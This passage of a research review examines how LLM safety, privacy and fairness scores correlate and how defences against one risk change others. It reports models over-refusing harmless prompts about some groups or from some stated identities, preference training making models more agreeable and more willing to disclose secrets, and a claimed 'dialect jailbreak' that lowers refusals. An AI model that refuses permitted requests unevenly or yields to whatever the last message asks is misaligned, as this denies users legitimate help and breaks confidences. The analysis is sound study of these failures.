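The published scores for those 20 models give a correlation of −0.67 between jailbreak resistance and privacy. The correlation is −0.46 if the five Qwen models are averaged and counted as one, and −0.30 if they are left out, so a single model family can change the result considerably. None of these figures is a good estimate for all 121 models, because choosing only the top 20 makes the correlation more negative. A model with a low score in one area needs high scores elsewhere to make the list.

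If the 121 models were only as informative as 40 independent ones, the confidence interval for the correlation between privacy and safety alignment would run from about 0.08 to 0.62. The interval for safety alignment and over-refusal, whose correlation is −0.22, would run from about −0.50 to 0.10 and include zero. The interval for jailbreak resistance and over-refusal would still exclude zero, running from −0.63 to −0.09.

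Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how unstable such results can be with few models. In their first seven models, those that were better at avoiding harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. One of their strongest results was a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of compliance with harmful requests, but its interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled whole developers instead of single models.

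### General capability as a hidden cause

Two scores can also correlate because both depend on how capable a model is. To test this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined the results into one capability score, the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%), and correlated it with scores on a range of safety tests.

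About half of the safety tests largely followed capability. A developer could improve those scores by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. The jailbreak tests and most of the bias tests did not follow capability in this way:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
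| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading changes) | 0.66 |
| Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, when the story does not give the answer | −0.37 |
| BBQ, when the story gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Two other bias tests | 0.29 and 0.33 |

The two halves of BBQ give opposite results. In the half where the story contains the answer, a model mainly needs to read well, so a fairness score that averages both halves may reflect reading ability more than bias.

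To see what capability can do to a correlation between two areas, write $r_{XZ}$ and $r_{YZ}$ for the correlations of scores $X$ and $Y$ with capability $Z$, and $\rho$ for the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ after adjusting for capability. Then

$$r_{XY} = r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ} + \rho\,\sqrt{(1 - r_{XZ}^2)(1 - r_{YZ}^2)}$$

Scores on TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE, two benchmarks in aiXamine, correlate with capability at 0.81 and 0.66. Even if capability were the only thing linking them, they would correlate with each other at about 0.53. Capability may therefore explain some of the strongest correlations that Deniz and colleagues found, such as 0.73 between factual accuracy and secure programming.

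Capability can also hide a relationship between two areas. In a hypothetical case, two scores have a correlation of 0.3 after adjusting for capability, but capability correlates at 0.5 with one score and −0.5 with the other. The observed correlation is then $-0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.75 \approx -0.03$, so the areas look unrelated. This could be happening with privacy, but neither study can show this, because Ren and colleagues included no privacy or toxicity tests, and Deniz and colleagues did not adjust their correlations for capability.

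In later studies, safety does not simply follow capability, though the results vary. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between capability and jailbreak resistance in 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 after expanding the group to 41. The negative relationship from 2024 had disappeared, perhaps because companies had trained their more capable models harder against jailbreaks. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak link between capability and a model's tendency towards unsafe behaviour. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that followed instructions better were generally safer when operating a computer through long tasks. The relationship seems to depend on the task and the models, so a correlation from one study can't be used to correct another.

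### What a single safety score hides

Models' scores on different capability tests vary together much more than their scores on different safety tests do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores on ten capability tests across 156 models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on eight safety tests and 134 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. One factor accounted for only 47% of the variation, and three were needed to reach 77%.

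They named these factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. On the first factor, scores on tests of refusing harmful requests were negatively correlated with scores on a test of answering harmless ones, at around −0.7. Test names were a poor guide to the grouping. For example, Do-Not-Answer, which checks whether models decline harmful requests, was grouped with TruthfulQA rather than with the other refusal tests. The analysis had no dedicated test of privacy or bias, so adding those areas might have required more factors.

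A plain average of such tests contains a choice that is easy to miss. Five of the eight tests reward refusing harmful requests and only one is dedicated to over-refusal, so the average favours models that refuse a lot. Weights make the choice explicit. If $s_i$ is a model's score in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that area, with weights that add up to 1, the combined score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

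Take GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-27B, and suppose that only jailbreak resistance and privacy count. With weight $w$ on jailbreaks, the two models tie when

$$51.4\,w + 91.1\,(1 - w) = 99.5\,w + 48.4\,(1 - w)$$

This gives $w \approx 0.47$. Given the same test results, someone who puts 45% of the weight on jailbreaks will prefer GPT-4o, and someone who puts 50% on them will prefer Qwen.

Deniz and colleagues weighted all nine scores in six ways, each for a different use. Among the 15 models with the highest unweighted averages, four ranked first under at least one set of weights. GPT-4o ranked first for research, where privacy, fairness and factual accuracy counted most, but fourteenth as a coding assistant, where secure code and resistance to attack mattered most. On average, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs.

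Rankings were more stable across the full set of models. The researchers also tried 10,000 random sets of weights, and one of the four models with the highest plain averages ranked first in 82% of them. A random set of weights put a typical pair from the full set in the same order as the plain average about 89% of the time. A single score can therefore help a buyer rule out weak models, but it is a poor way to choose among the best ones.

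A buyer that cannot accept leaks, such as a hospital, would do better to set a minimum privacy score, because in any average a high score for resisting jailbreaks can offset a low score for leaking addresses. The minimum should apply to each privacy test separately. GPT-5 mini's overall privacy score of 69 looks tolerable, but it includes a 10 on the email address test.

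## Does reducing one risk raise another?

Reducing one risk often raises another, but a defence can also reduce a risk that it wasn't designed for. Researchers measure these effects, called cross-risk interactions, by testing the same model with and without a defence. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines such interactions in safety, fairness and privacy. The revised version covers 32 defended models and 166 comparisons, and in 77.1% of the comparisons a risk that the defence did not target changed significantly. Earlier studies of private training and preference training had already given reasons to expect such changes.

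### Private training and small groups

The best-understood interaction is between differential privacy and accuracy for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a program to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, the program recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, which were still common. With differentially private training, it recognised only 77% of the 8s but 98% of the 2s.

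The gap comes from the clipping and noise in private training. Unfamiliar examples have longer gradients, because the model has more to learn from them, so clipping removes more of their influence. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient was about 12 for the 8s and below 3 for the common digits. Suppose, to simplify, that all 500 images of an 8 pull the model in one direction with a length of 12, and that 6,000 images of another digit pull with a length of 3. The 8s then have a third as much influence as the other digit:

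$$\frac{500 \times 12}{6000 \times 3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If training clips every gradient to a length of 1, they have only a twelfth as much:

$$\frac{500 \times 1}{6000 \times 1} = \frac{1}{12}$$

The noise then hides much of the signal left after clipping, since a typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from using both together.

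Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in a program that classified tweets as positive or negative. They trained it on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African American English, and private training reduced accuracy much more on the African American English tweets. Private training limits how much a model can learn from any one record, so the model learns poorly from groups with few records.

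Lower accuracy for a group is different from a stereotype about it. Later results on bias are mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning with differential privacy can make language models worse at telling positive from negative examples for protected groups. The effect depended on the strength of the privacy protection and on the data.

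Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested Google's privately trained VaultGemma against two ordinary Gemma models. VaultGemma showed less bias in the probabilities it gave to stereotyped and other sentences. It was not reliably less biased when writing text, answering questions, or making predictions such as a person's income from a short profile. One of the ordinary models was the same size as VaultGemma but from a newer family, and the other was from the same family but twice as large, so privacy may not explain all the differences. VaultGemma may also have learned stereotypes less well because it was worse at learning in general.

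Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for its original training data. They then asked it to write articles on those 124 topics and checked each claim against the real article. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% under weak privacy protection ($\varepsilon = 16$) and 31.6% under somewhat stronger protection ($\varepsilon = 8$). GPT-J had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so the more private model had learned nothing measurable about the new topics. It made false claims in place of the facts it had failed to learn. This is a particular concern in medicine, where both privacy and accuracy matter.

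### Preference training and the habit of saying yes

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters before and after preference training. They used about 100,000 examples from a public dataset in which people had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. The average changes were:

| Property | Change after preference training |
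|---|---|
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | 31% lower |
| Toxicity | About the same |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower |
| Disclosure of private details from the conversation | 12% higher |

The training had two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate the preferred answers, which caused most of the rise in stereotype agreement and most of the fall in truthfulness. In the second, they learned from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, which caused most of the rise in disclosure. Toxicity rose slightly in the first stage and fell in the second, likely because 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

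The best and worst results may have the same cause. The ethics test described 983 immoral acts and asked whether each was wrong, so the right answer was always "yes". The bias test asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, so it should always have answered "no". A model that had only learned to say yes more often would look both more ethical and more biased. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had become more inclined to agree with users. Adding harmless acts to the ethics test and true statements to the bias test would help show whether the models' judgments had changed or they had only become more agreeable.

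The privacy result also fits this explanation. In that test, a user told the model a private detail, asked it to keep it secret, and then asked for the detail. A more compliant model will more often do what the last message asks. The result is weak evidence about memorised training data, which the test did not measure.

### Nine measures, with and without a defence

Meng and colleagues tested a wider range of defences on nine measures. They scaled each one so that a higher score means more risk:

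| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Safety | Complying with harmful requests; refusing harmless ones; toxic output |
| Fairness | Failing to recognise stereotypes; agreeing with them; answering biased questions |
| Privacy | Judging privacy situations differently from people; answering requests for private information; revealing email addresses from the Enron collection |

None of the nine is a jailbreak test. The closest is the measure of compliance with harmful requests, which the study calls misuse.

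To compare measures with different ranges, the researchers used the relative change rate. If $\bar{p}_{\text{pre}}$ is a model's average risk score over five runs without the defence and $\bar{p}_{\text{post}}$ is its average with the defence, then

$$\mathrm{RCR} = \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{post}} - \bar{p}_{\text{pre}}}{\max(\bar{p}_{\text{pre}},\ 0.001)} \times 100\%$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The researchers called a statistically significant increase in risk a conflict and a statistically significant decrease a synergy.

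One of their most striking cases is a version of Mistral-7B whose developers had used unlearning to make it safer against harmful requests and jailbreaks. The original model gave the right address in 33.8% of attempts to extract Enron email addresses, and the safer version did so in 54.1%:

$$\mathrm{RCR} = \frac{0.541 - 0.338}{0.338} \times 100\% \approx 60.1\%$$

Both versions refused every direct request for private information, so a tester who used only direct questions would have concluded that the defence had no effect on privacy. The same tester would also have missed a change in bias. Neither version answered any directly biased questions, but agreement with stereotypes rose from 19.1% to 48.8%.

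The rise in leaked email addresses probably happened because the defence made the model more likely to complete the pattern in the prompt, either from memory or by guessing an address from a person's name. It is less likely that the model had memorised more addresses, because training it to refuse harmful requests gives it no new ones unless the training data included some. A person whose address is leaked is exposed either way, but removing records from the training data would prevent only the leaks from memory.

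### Two sets of models

Each defence had six measures outside its target area, so 32 models gave 192 comparisons. Meng and colleagues left 26 of these out of their totals because the risk was very low at first and changed little. The remaining 166 come from two different sets of models:

| | Controlled tests | Models released by others |
|---|---|---|
| Defended models | 18 | 14 |
| Comparisons | 97 | 69 |
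| Significant increases in risk | 42 | 41 |
| Significant decreases in risk | 37 | 8 |
| No significant change | 18 | 20 |

For the controlled tests, the team applied the same six defences to three small models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They kept only versions in which the defence reduced its target risk about as much as originally reported. General knowledge scores fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, so severe damage to the models is unlikely to explain the side effects. Harmful and helpful side effects were nearly balanced in this half of the study.

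In the models released by others, harmful side effects were about five times as common as helpful ones. Users might actually download these models, but their results are harder to interpret because their base models and training differ, and four of the 14 come from the same parent. The researchers did not report a test of general knowledge for them, so some of the added risk may come from training that damaged the model more broadly. The 77.1% figure combines both sets and counts helpful changes as well as harmful ones, so it is not the chance that a defence will make something worse.

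### Fairness defences worsened privacy most often

In the controlled tests, the side effects depended heavily on which risk the defence targeted. The table shows the number of significant changes. The figures for how safety defences affected privacy and how privacy defences affected safety come from subtraction using the published totals.

| Target of the defence | Other risk | Increases | Decreases |
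|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |

The released models show the same effect of fairness defences on privacy. In the four that had a fairness defence, all 12 privacy scores got worse, though not all of these changes were large or significant.

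In the controlled tests, the published scores changed by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in only 32 of the 97 comparisons. Risk increased in 17 of these and decreased in 15, so the balance remains when smaller changes are excluded. Eight of the 17 increases were privacy scores that got worse after a fairness defence, and no privacy score improved by that much after one, so the asymmetry is not just a product of many tiny changes.

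Agreement with stereotypes fell by between 0.08 and 0.46 after all six applications of a safety defence. This spillover makes sense because safety training teaches a model to reject offensive claims, and stereotypes are often offensive. The effect may not extend to unequal treatment in tasks such as hiring, which none of the nine measures covers.

One fairness defence seems to have made a model refuse less often. The larger Llama model answered 46% of requests for private information before the defence was applied and 78% afterwards. The fairness aim may not have caused this increase, because further training often weakens a model's earlier safety training even when the new data has nothing to do with safety.

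A developer also can't assume that a defence will have the same side effect in every model. One privacy defence raised compliance with harmful requests by 35.2% in the smallest model but lowered it by 12.4% and 15.5% in the other two.

### How reliable are the counts?

The significance tests are weaker than they look, because the five runs used the same prompts and differed only in random sampling. Some scores, including the Mistral leak scores, did not vary between runs. For those scores, almost any difference between two models counts as significant.

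Suppose a model and a defended version of it are tested on the same 200 prompts, and each always gives the same answer to a given prompt. The original fails 60 prompts. The defended version fails 66, because it fails 12 that the original passed and passes 6 that the original failed. Five runs will all show the same difference of six, which makes the increase look certain. But if each of those 18 results had been equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. A different set of prompts might well show no increase, so repeating the comparison with new prompts would be more informative than rerunning the old ones.

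The number of comparisons is a smaller problem. With a 5% error rate, 166 tests would give about eight false alarms if no defence had side effects, far fewer than the 128 significant changes in the study. Multiple testing could still explain some individual results, especially the smallest ones.

Percentage increases can also mislead when the starting risk is low. In one released model, agreement with stereotypes rose by 44%, from 5.9% to 8.5%. In another, compliance with harmful requests rose by 32%, from 69.1% to 91.5%. The second increase is smaller in relative terms but more than eight times as large in percentage points (22.4 versus 2.6). Meng and colleagues warn about this problem and publish the underlying scores.

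The choice of models limits how far the results apply. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and many belong to the Llama 2 generation from 2023. Companies usually train current assistants for several goals at once and add guard models, which this study excluded. The results are good evidence that risks interact, but they cannot show how common such interactions are in today's leading products.

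The researchers picked four cases in which a defence had increased another risk. To check whether any further training would have the same effect, they gave the same base models a similar amount of training on ordinary maths problems.

| Base model | Target of the defence | Risk measured | Change after defence | Change after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | Privacy | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
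| Llama, 1 billion | Fairness | Judging privacy differently from people | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Fairness | Judging privacy differently from people | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Fairness | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Maths training reproduced about a third of the increase in two cases and none of it in the other two, so further training alone does not explain these four results. But the researchers chose cases where the defence was already known to have done harm, which makes the defence more likely to look responsible. Maths problems are also very different from the text used to reduce bias. A closer comparison would train a model on text about social groups without trying to make it fairer. None of the four cases tested whether ordinary training makes a model answer more requests for private information, although an increase in such answers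 was among the largest effects of a fairness defence.

### Does training for privacy make a model less fair?

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, studied the opposite direction, from privacy to fairness. They did not measure memorised data or gaps between groups. Instead, they gave models questions that invited an unfair answer or a privacy violation, and another language model judged whether each response was appropriate. If $g(q, a)$ is 1 when answer $a$ to question $q$ is appropriate and 0 otherwise, a model's "awareness" over a set of questions $Q$ is

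$$r = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} g(q, a)$$

The team fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples of good answers about privacy. They also tried adding 1,000 examples about fairness. The table gives the percentage of appropriate answers for three models when training could change all the parameters:

| Training examples | Qwen2: fairness | Qwen2: privacy | Mistral: fairness | Mistral: privacy | Vicuna: fairness | Vicuna: privacy |
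|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 74.1 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 55.0 | 37.6 |
| Privacy | 36.5 | 82.7 | 52.9 | 78.1 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Privacy and fairness | 54.2 | 79.0 | 55.7 | 77.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 |

Training on privacy improved answers about privacy and worsened answers about fairness in all three models. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the two goals inside the model.

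Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning itself reduces fairness, because it can weaken what a model learned in its original safety training. In the mixed training, the researchers tried four fine-tuning methods on four models, always with equal numbers of fairness and privacy examples. Fairness scores fell in all 16 combinations, even though the training included examples of fair answers. Vicuna scored lower on fairness after mixed training than after training on privacy examples alone. In Llama 2, privacy scores also fell with every method.

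In a related experiment, training Qwen2 on privacy also reduced its share of appropriate responses to toxic and hateful prompts, from 67.2% to 45.0%. Narrow training may therefore disrupt more than fairness. Fine-tuning the same models on neutral text, as Meng and colleagues did with maths problems, would help separate this general effect from a specific conflict between fairness and privacy.

### Do some neurons serve two risks?

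Both teams looked for an explanation in the models' neurons, the small units of a network whose output, or activation, depends on the input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron makes a model both less biased and more likely to reveal private data, training that strengthens it will reduce one risk and increase the other.

Meng and colleagues searched for such neurons in seven cases:

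1. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to a risky answer, such as "Yes" to a scenario that violates someone's privacy. For each risk they kept the top 0.3% to 2.2%.
2. They took the neurons that appeared on the lists for both risks, raised and lowered the activation of each one, and measured the effect on the probability of the risky answers.
3. They called a neuron conflict-entangled if raising its activation reduced one risk and increased the other.

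Each case had between 30 and 185 of these neurons. To test whether they mattered, the researchers returned them to their original activations while leaving the rest of the defended model alone. Let $P_B$, $P_D$ and $P_R$ be the probability of a risky answer in the original model, the defended model and the partly restored model. The share of the increase that disappears is

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{P_D - P_R}{P_D - P_B}$$

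In the smallest Llama model, a fairness defence raised the probability of a risky answer about privacy from 0.142 to 0.552. Restoring 52 neurons lowered it to 0.427, a recovery of about 30% of the increase. Across the five cases where a defence had increased another risk, recovery ranged from 21.5% to 94.8%. Restoring equally large random sets of similar neurons had almost no effect, with recoveries between −3.5% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons contribute to the interaction. However, more than half of the increase remained in three of the five cases, so other parts of the model must also be involved.

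The team then tried to prevent the problem by freezing these neurons, keeping their parameters fixed while the defence trained the rest of the model. In one case, a privacy defence had raised compliance with harmful requests from 37.1% to 50.2%. With 83 neurons frozen, compliance rose only to 41.9%, so freezing prevented 63% of the increase. The defence still met its original privacy target. Freezing reduced the unwanted increase in all five cases, and general knowledge stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the original model's.

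In one of the five cases, freezing lowered the second risk well below its original level, so it must have done more than block the side effect. The researchers did not report what happens when they freeze the same number of random neurons. In each case, they also reported only the risk that freezing was meant to guard against, and other risks could have changed too. A developer has to know in advance which second risk to guard against, so freezing cannot replace a broad set of tests.

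Qian and colleagues used a simpler method called SPIN, which changes the original model without any fine-tuning. It works on individual weights, the numbers that connect one part of a network to another, although the study calls them neurons. For each weight $W_{ij}$, it estimates how much the model's error $L$ on a set of examples would change if the weight were zero:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

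SPIN sets to zero the weights that score highest for both fairness and privacy, except those that matter for general ability. In Mistral, it changes at most about 30 weights out of the 59 million in each block it edits. In Qwen2, the share of appropriate answers rose from 66.8% to 75.0% for fairness and from 74.1% to 84.5% for privacy. Both scores also rose in the other three main models, and general ability hardly changed.

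These gains are a weaker test of the shared-neuron theory than the experiments by Meng and colleagues, because SPIN removes weights that matter for both subjects without checking whether they push in opposite directions. In the seven cases Meng and colleagues examined, many shared neurons moved both risks the same way, and in six of them these neurons outnumbered the conflicting ones. Finding a shared neuron is therefore not enough to show a conflict.

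SPIN may also work partly by making models more cautious. Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often after SPIN, and the judge could count a refusal as an appropriate answer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a model that understands a problem from one that is merely sensitive to the topic. They tested general knowledge and reading, but not whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions about race or personal data, so part of the improvement could be over-refusal.

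## Do safety measures protect all groups of users equally?

A defence can reduce a risk on average and still work badly for some people. A toxicity filter may block harmless messages in one dialect more often than in another, and a guard model may catch dangerous requests in English but miss them in a language with little training data. Silva and Oduro found that most studies of racial harm from safety measures appear as AI ethics research.

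### Two kinds of error

A filter can block a harmless message or miss a harmful one. For a group $g$, the two error rates are

$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{harmless},\ g), \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_g = P(\text{missed} \mid \text{harmful},\ g)$$

If a filter's false positive rate differs between groups, it wrongly blocks some people more often than others, and if its false negative rate differs, it protects some people less.

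In this invented example, a filter screens the same number of messages in two dialects:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages blocked | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

The gaps are 4 and 15 percentage points. If 90% of the service's messages are in dialect A, the filter's overall accuracy is still about 97%, so a tester who looked only at the average would see nothing wrong.

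The remedy depends on which errors are more common in dialect B. If the filter blocked more harmless messages in that dialect but missed fewer harmful ones, its scores would be too high for the dialect, and a higher threshold could help. Here both errors are more common in dialect B, so the filter is worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in that dialect. Moving the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other.

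It also matters who each error harms. A wrongly blocked message mainly harms its writer, while missed abuse harms its target, who may belong to a different group.

### Dialect in toxicity classifiers

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence of wrongful blocking. The team examined two collections of tweets, labelled by crowd workers, that researchers often used to train toxicity classifiers. One had about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. In the smaller collection, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

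The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. The second wrongly marked harmless tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. The first classifier was still more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%) than on white-typical English (87.5%), but only because the crowd workers had labelled nearly all the tweets in African American English offensive, which left few harmless ones to get wrong.

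The team measured errors against the crowd workers' labels, so the true rate of wrongful flags could be higher if the workers had mistaken harmless tweets for offensive ones. A separate check used tweets by people who had stated their race, without relying on these labels or the guesses about dialect. The classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets by African Americans. This suggests bias if the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, as Sap and colleagues assumed.

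A biased classifier can also affect what a language model writes. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) evaluated text from detoxified models using human judges and automatic measures, and found that detoxification made the models less useful when the input was in African American English or mentioned a minority group. They traced this to misleading patterns in toxicity datasets. If a dialect's ordinary words often appear in text labelled toxic, a model that learns to avoid toxic text also learns to avoid the dialect.

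Preference training may have a similar effect today. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for text in African American English than for text in mainstream white English. The models also often gave text in the dialect lower scores. But safety training does not always make dialect differences worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 changed its style more in response to African American English than the standard version did. Even so, Hofmann and colleagues showed that prejudice against the dialect can survive safety training.

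### Do current filters repeat the pattern?

Some current filters still make more mistakes with certain dialects, though the mistakes are not always of the same kind. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in five dialects. The table shows results for three of the dialects. NSFW-T is an open classifier from 2022, and LatentGuard compares prompts with a list of harmful concepts.

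| Filter | Prompts flagged | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| NSFW-T | Harmful | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| LatentGuard | Harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| LatentGuard | Harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harmless | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

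In African American English, NSFW-T flagged about 17 points more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts, so a higher threshold might correct most of the difference. In Chicano English, it flagged 28 points more of the harmless prompts but only 5 points more of the harmful ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Kim and colleagues also count LatentGuard's higher detection of harmful prompts in dialect as over-flagging. The difference shows that the filter reacts to wording, but catching more harmful prompts is hardly a failure to protect users.

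OpenAI's filter almost never blocked a harmless prompt in any dialect. It missed 70% of harmful prompts in standard English and up to 4.6 percentage points more in dialect, a small difference by comparison.

To check whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual text, the team added enough random typos to the standard prompts to change each prompt's numerical representation about as much as the dialect had. Typos hardly affected how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so its false positives on dialect prompts come from features of the dialects. For OpenAI's filter, typos alone reproduced about 60% of the drop for Jamaican English and 37% of the drop for African American English, so part of its gap comes from a general weakness with unusual spelling.

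No native speaker wrote or checked the prompts, which is the study's main limitation. One rewrite turned a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" into "a sick jump trick and stuff", which sounds more like a caricature than a translation. On one measure of similarity in meaning, harmless prompts rewritten in Chicano English scored 0.61 against the originals, only slightly above the 0.56 for two different prompts on the same topic. The measure may handle dialect poorly, and translating the prompts back showed little change in content. Still, the largest gap in the study comes from the prompts with the least certain translations.

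Kim and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by retraining a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T. When all the training prompts were in standard English, the classifier's rates of wrongful flags for dialect and standard English differed by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. This is encouraging, but the retrained classifier was almost perfectly accurate, which suggests the test was easy. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, so the classifier could partly tell them apart by source, and real messages would be harder to classify.

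### Text about a group

There is more evidence on how the guard models that companies use with chatbots treat text about groups than on how they treat text in those groups' dialects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on web sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of the sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard showed the same pattern.

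These rates measure how often the guards flagged sentences, not how often they were wrong. The sentences came from a set that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, and one of those filters was a list of sexual words. If web pages about women and transgender people contain more pornography, even a perfectly accurate guard would flag them more often. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guards flagged. But the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked the students whether to remove the text from training data, not whether a chatbot should say it.

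Filters probably protect groups unequally in part because they rely on group names. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they blocked too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs because these contained words such as "Gays" or "Muslims". The same reliance made them miss coded hate speech that names no group, especially against LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities.

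Chat models can refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who was proud to be Jewish, saying that its answer might seem discriminatory. The models also protected groups unequally from harmful output. Airavata, a model from India, produced harmful output for 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any of the models.

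### When users say who they are

A model may also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking. In 2024 Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies and found that it was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user appeared to be young, female or Asian American.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a related effect in Gemma-3-12B, a newer model than GPT-3.5. They asked it to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user first said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with a white one, while a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. A Qwen model they also tested never refused.

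Most of these "refusals" had little to do with safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals, and users who said they were white received the most, 15. In nearly all the rest, the model avoided the task in some other way, such as by asking for the full prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. The difference between groups still matters because the model did this much more often for the Black user, who would have to ask again, even though only one word of the prompt had changed.

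Haq and Saldías also report that instructions in African American English or Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, act as a "dialect jailbreak" that lowers refusals. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation:

| Version of the prompt | Evasive replies, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Biography, Black user | 630 |
| Biography, white or Singaporean user (average) | 424 |
| No biography, standard English | 95 |
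| No biography, African American English | 116 |
| No biography, Singlish | 16 |

Most of the drop came from leaving out the biography. Without a biography, prompts in African American English drew slightly more evasive replies than prompts in standard English, so there is little sign that the dialect acts as a jailbreak. Singlish itself may have had a small effect.

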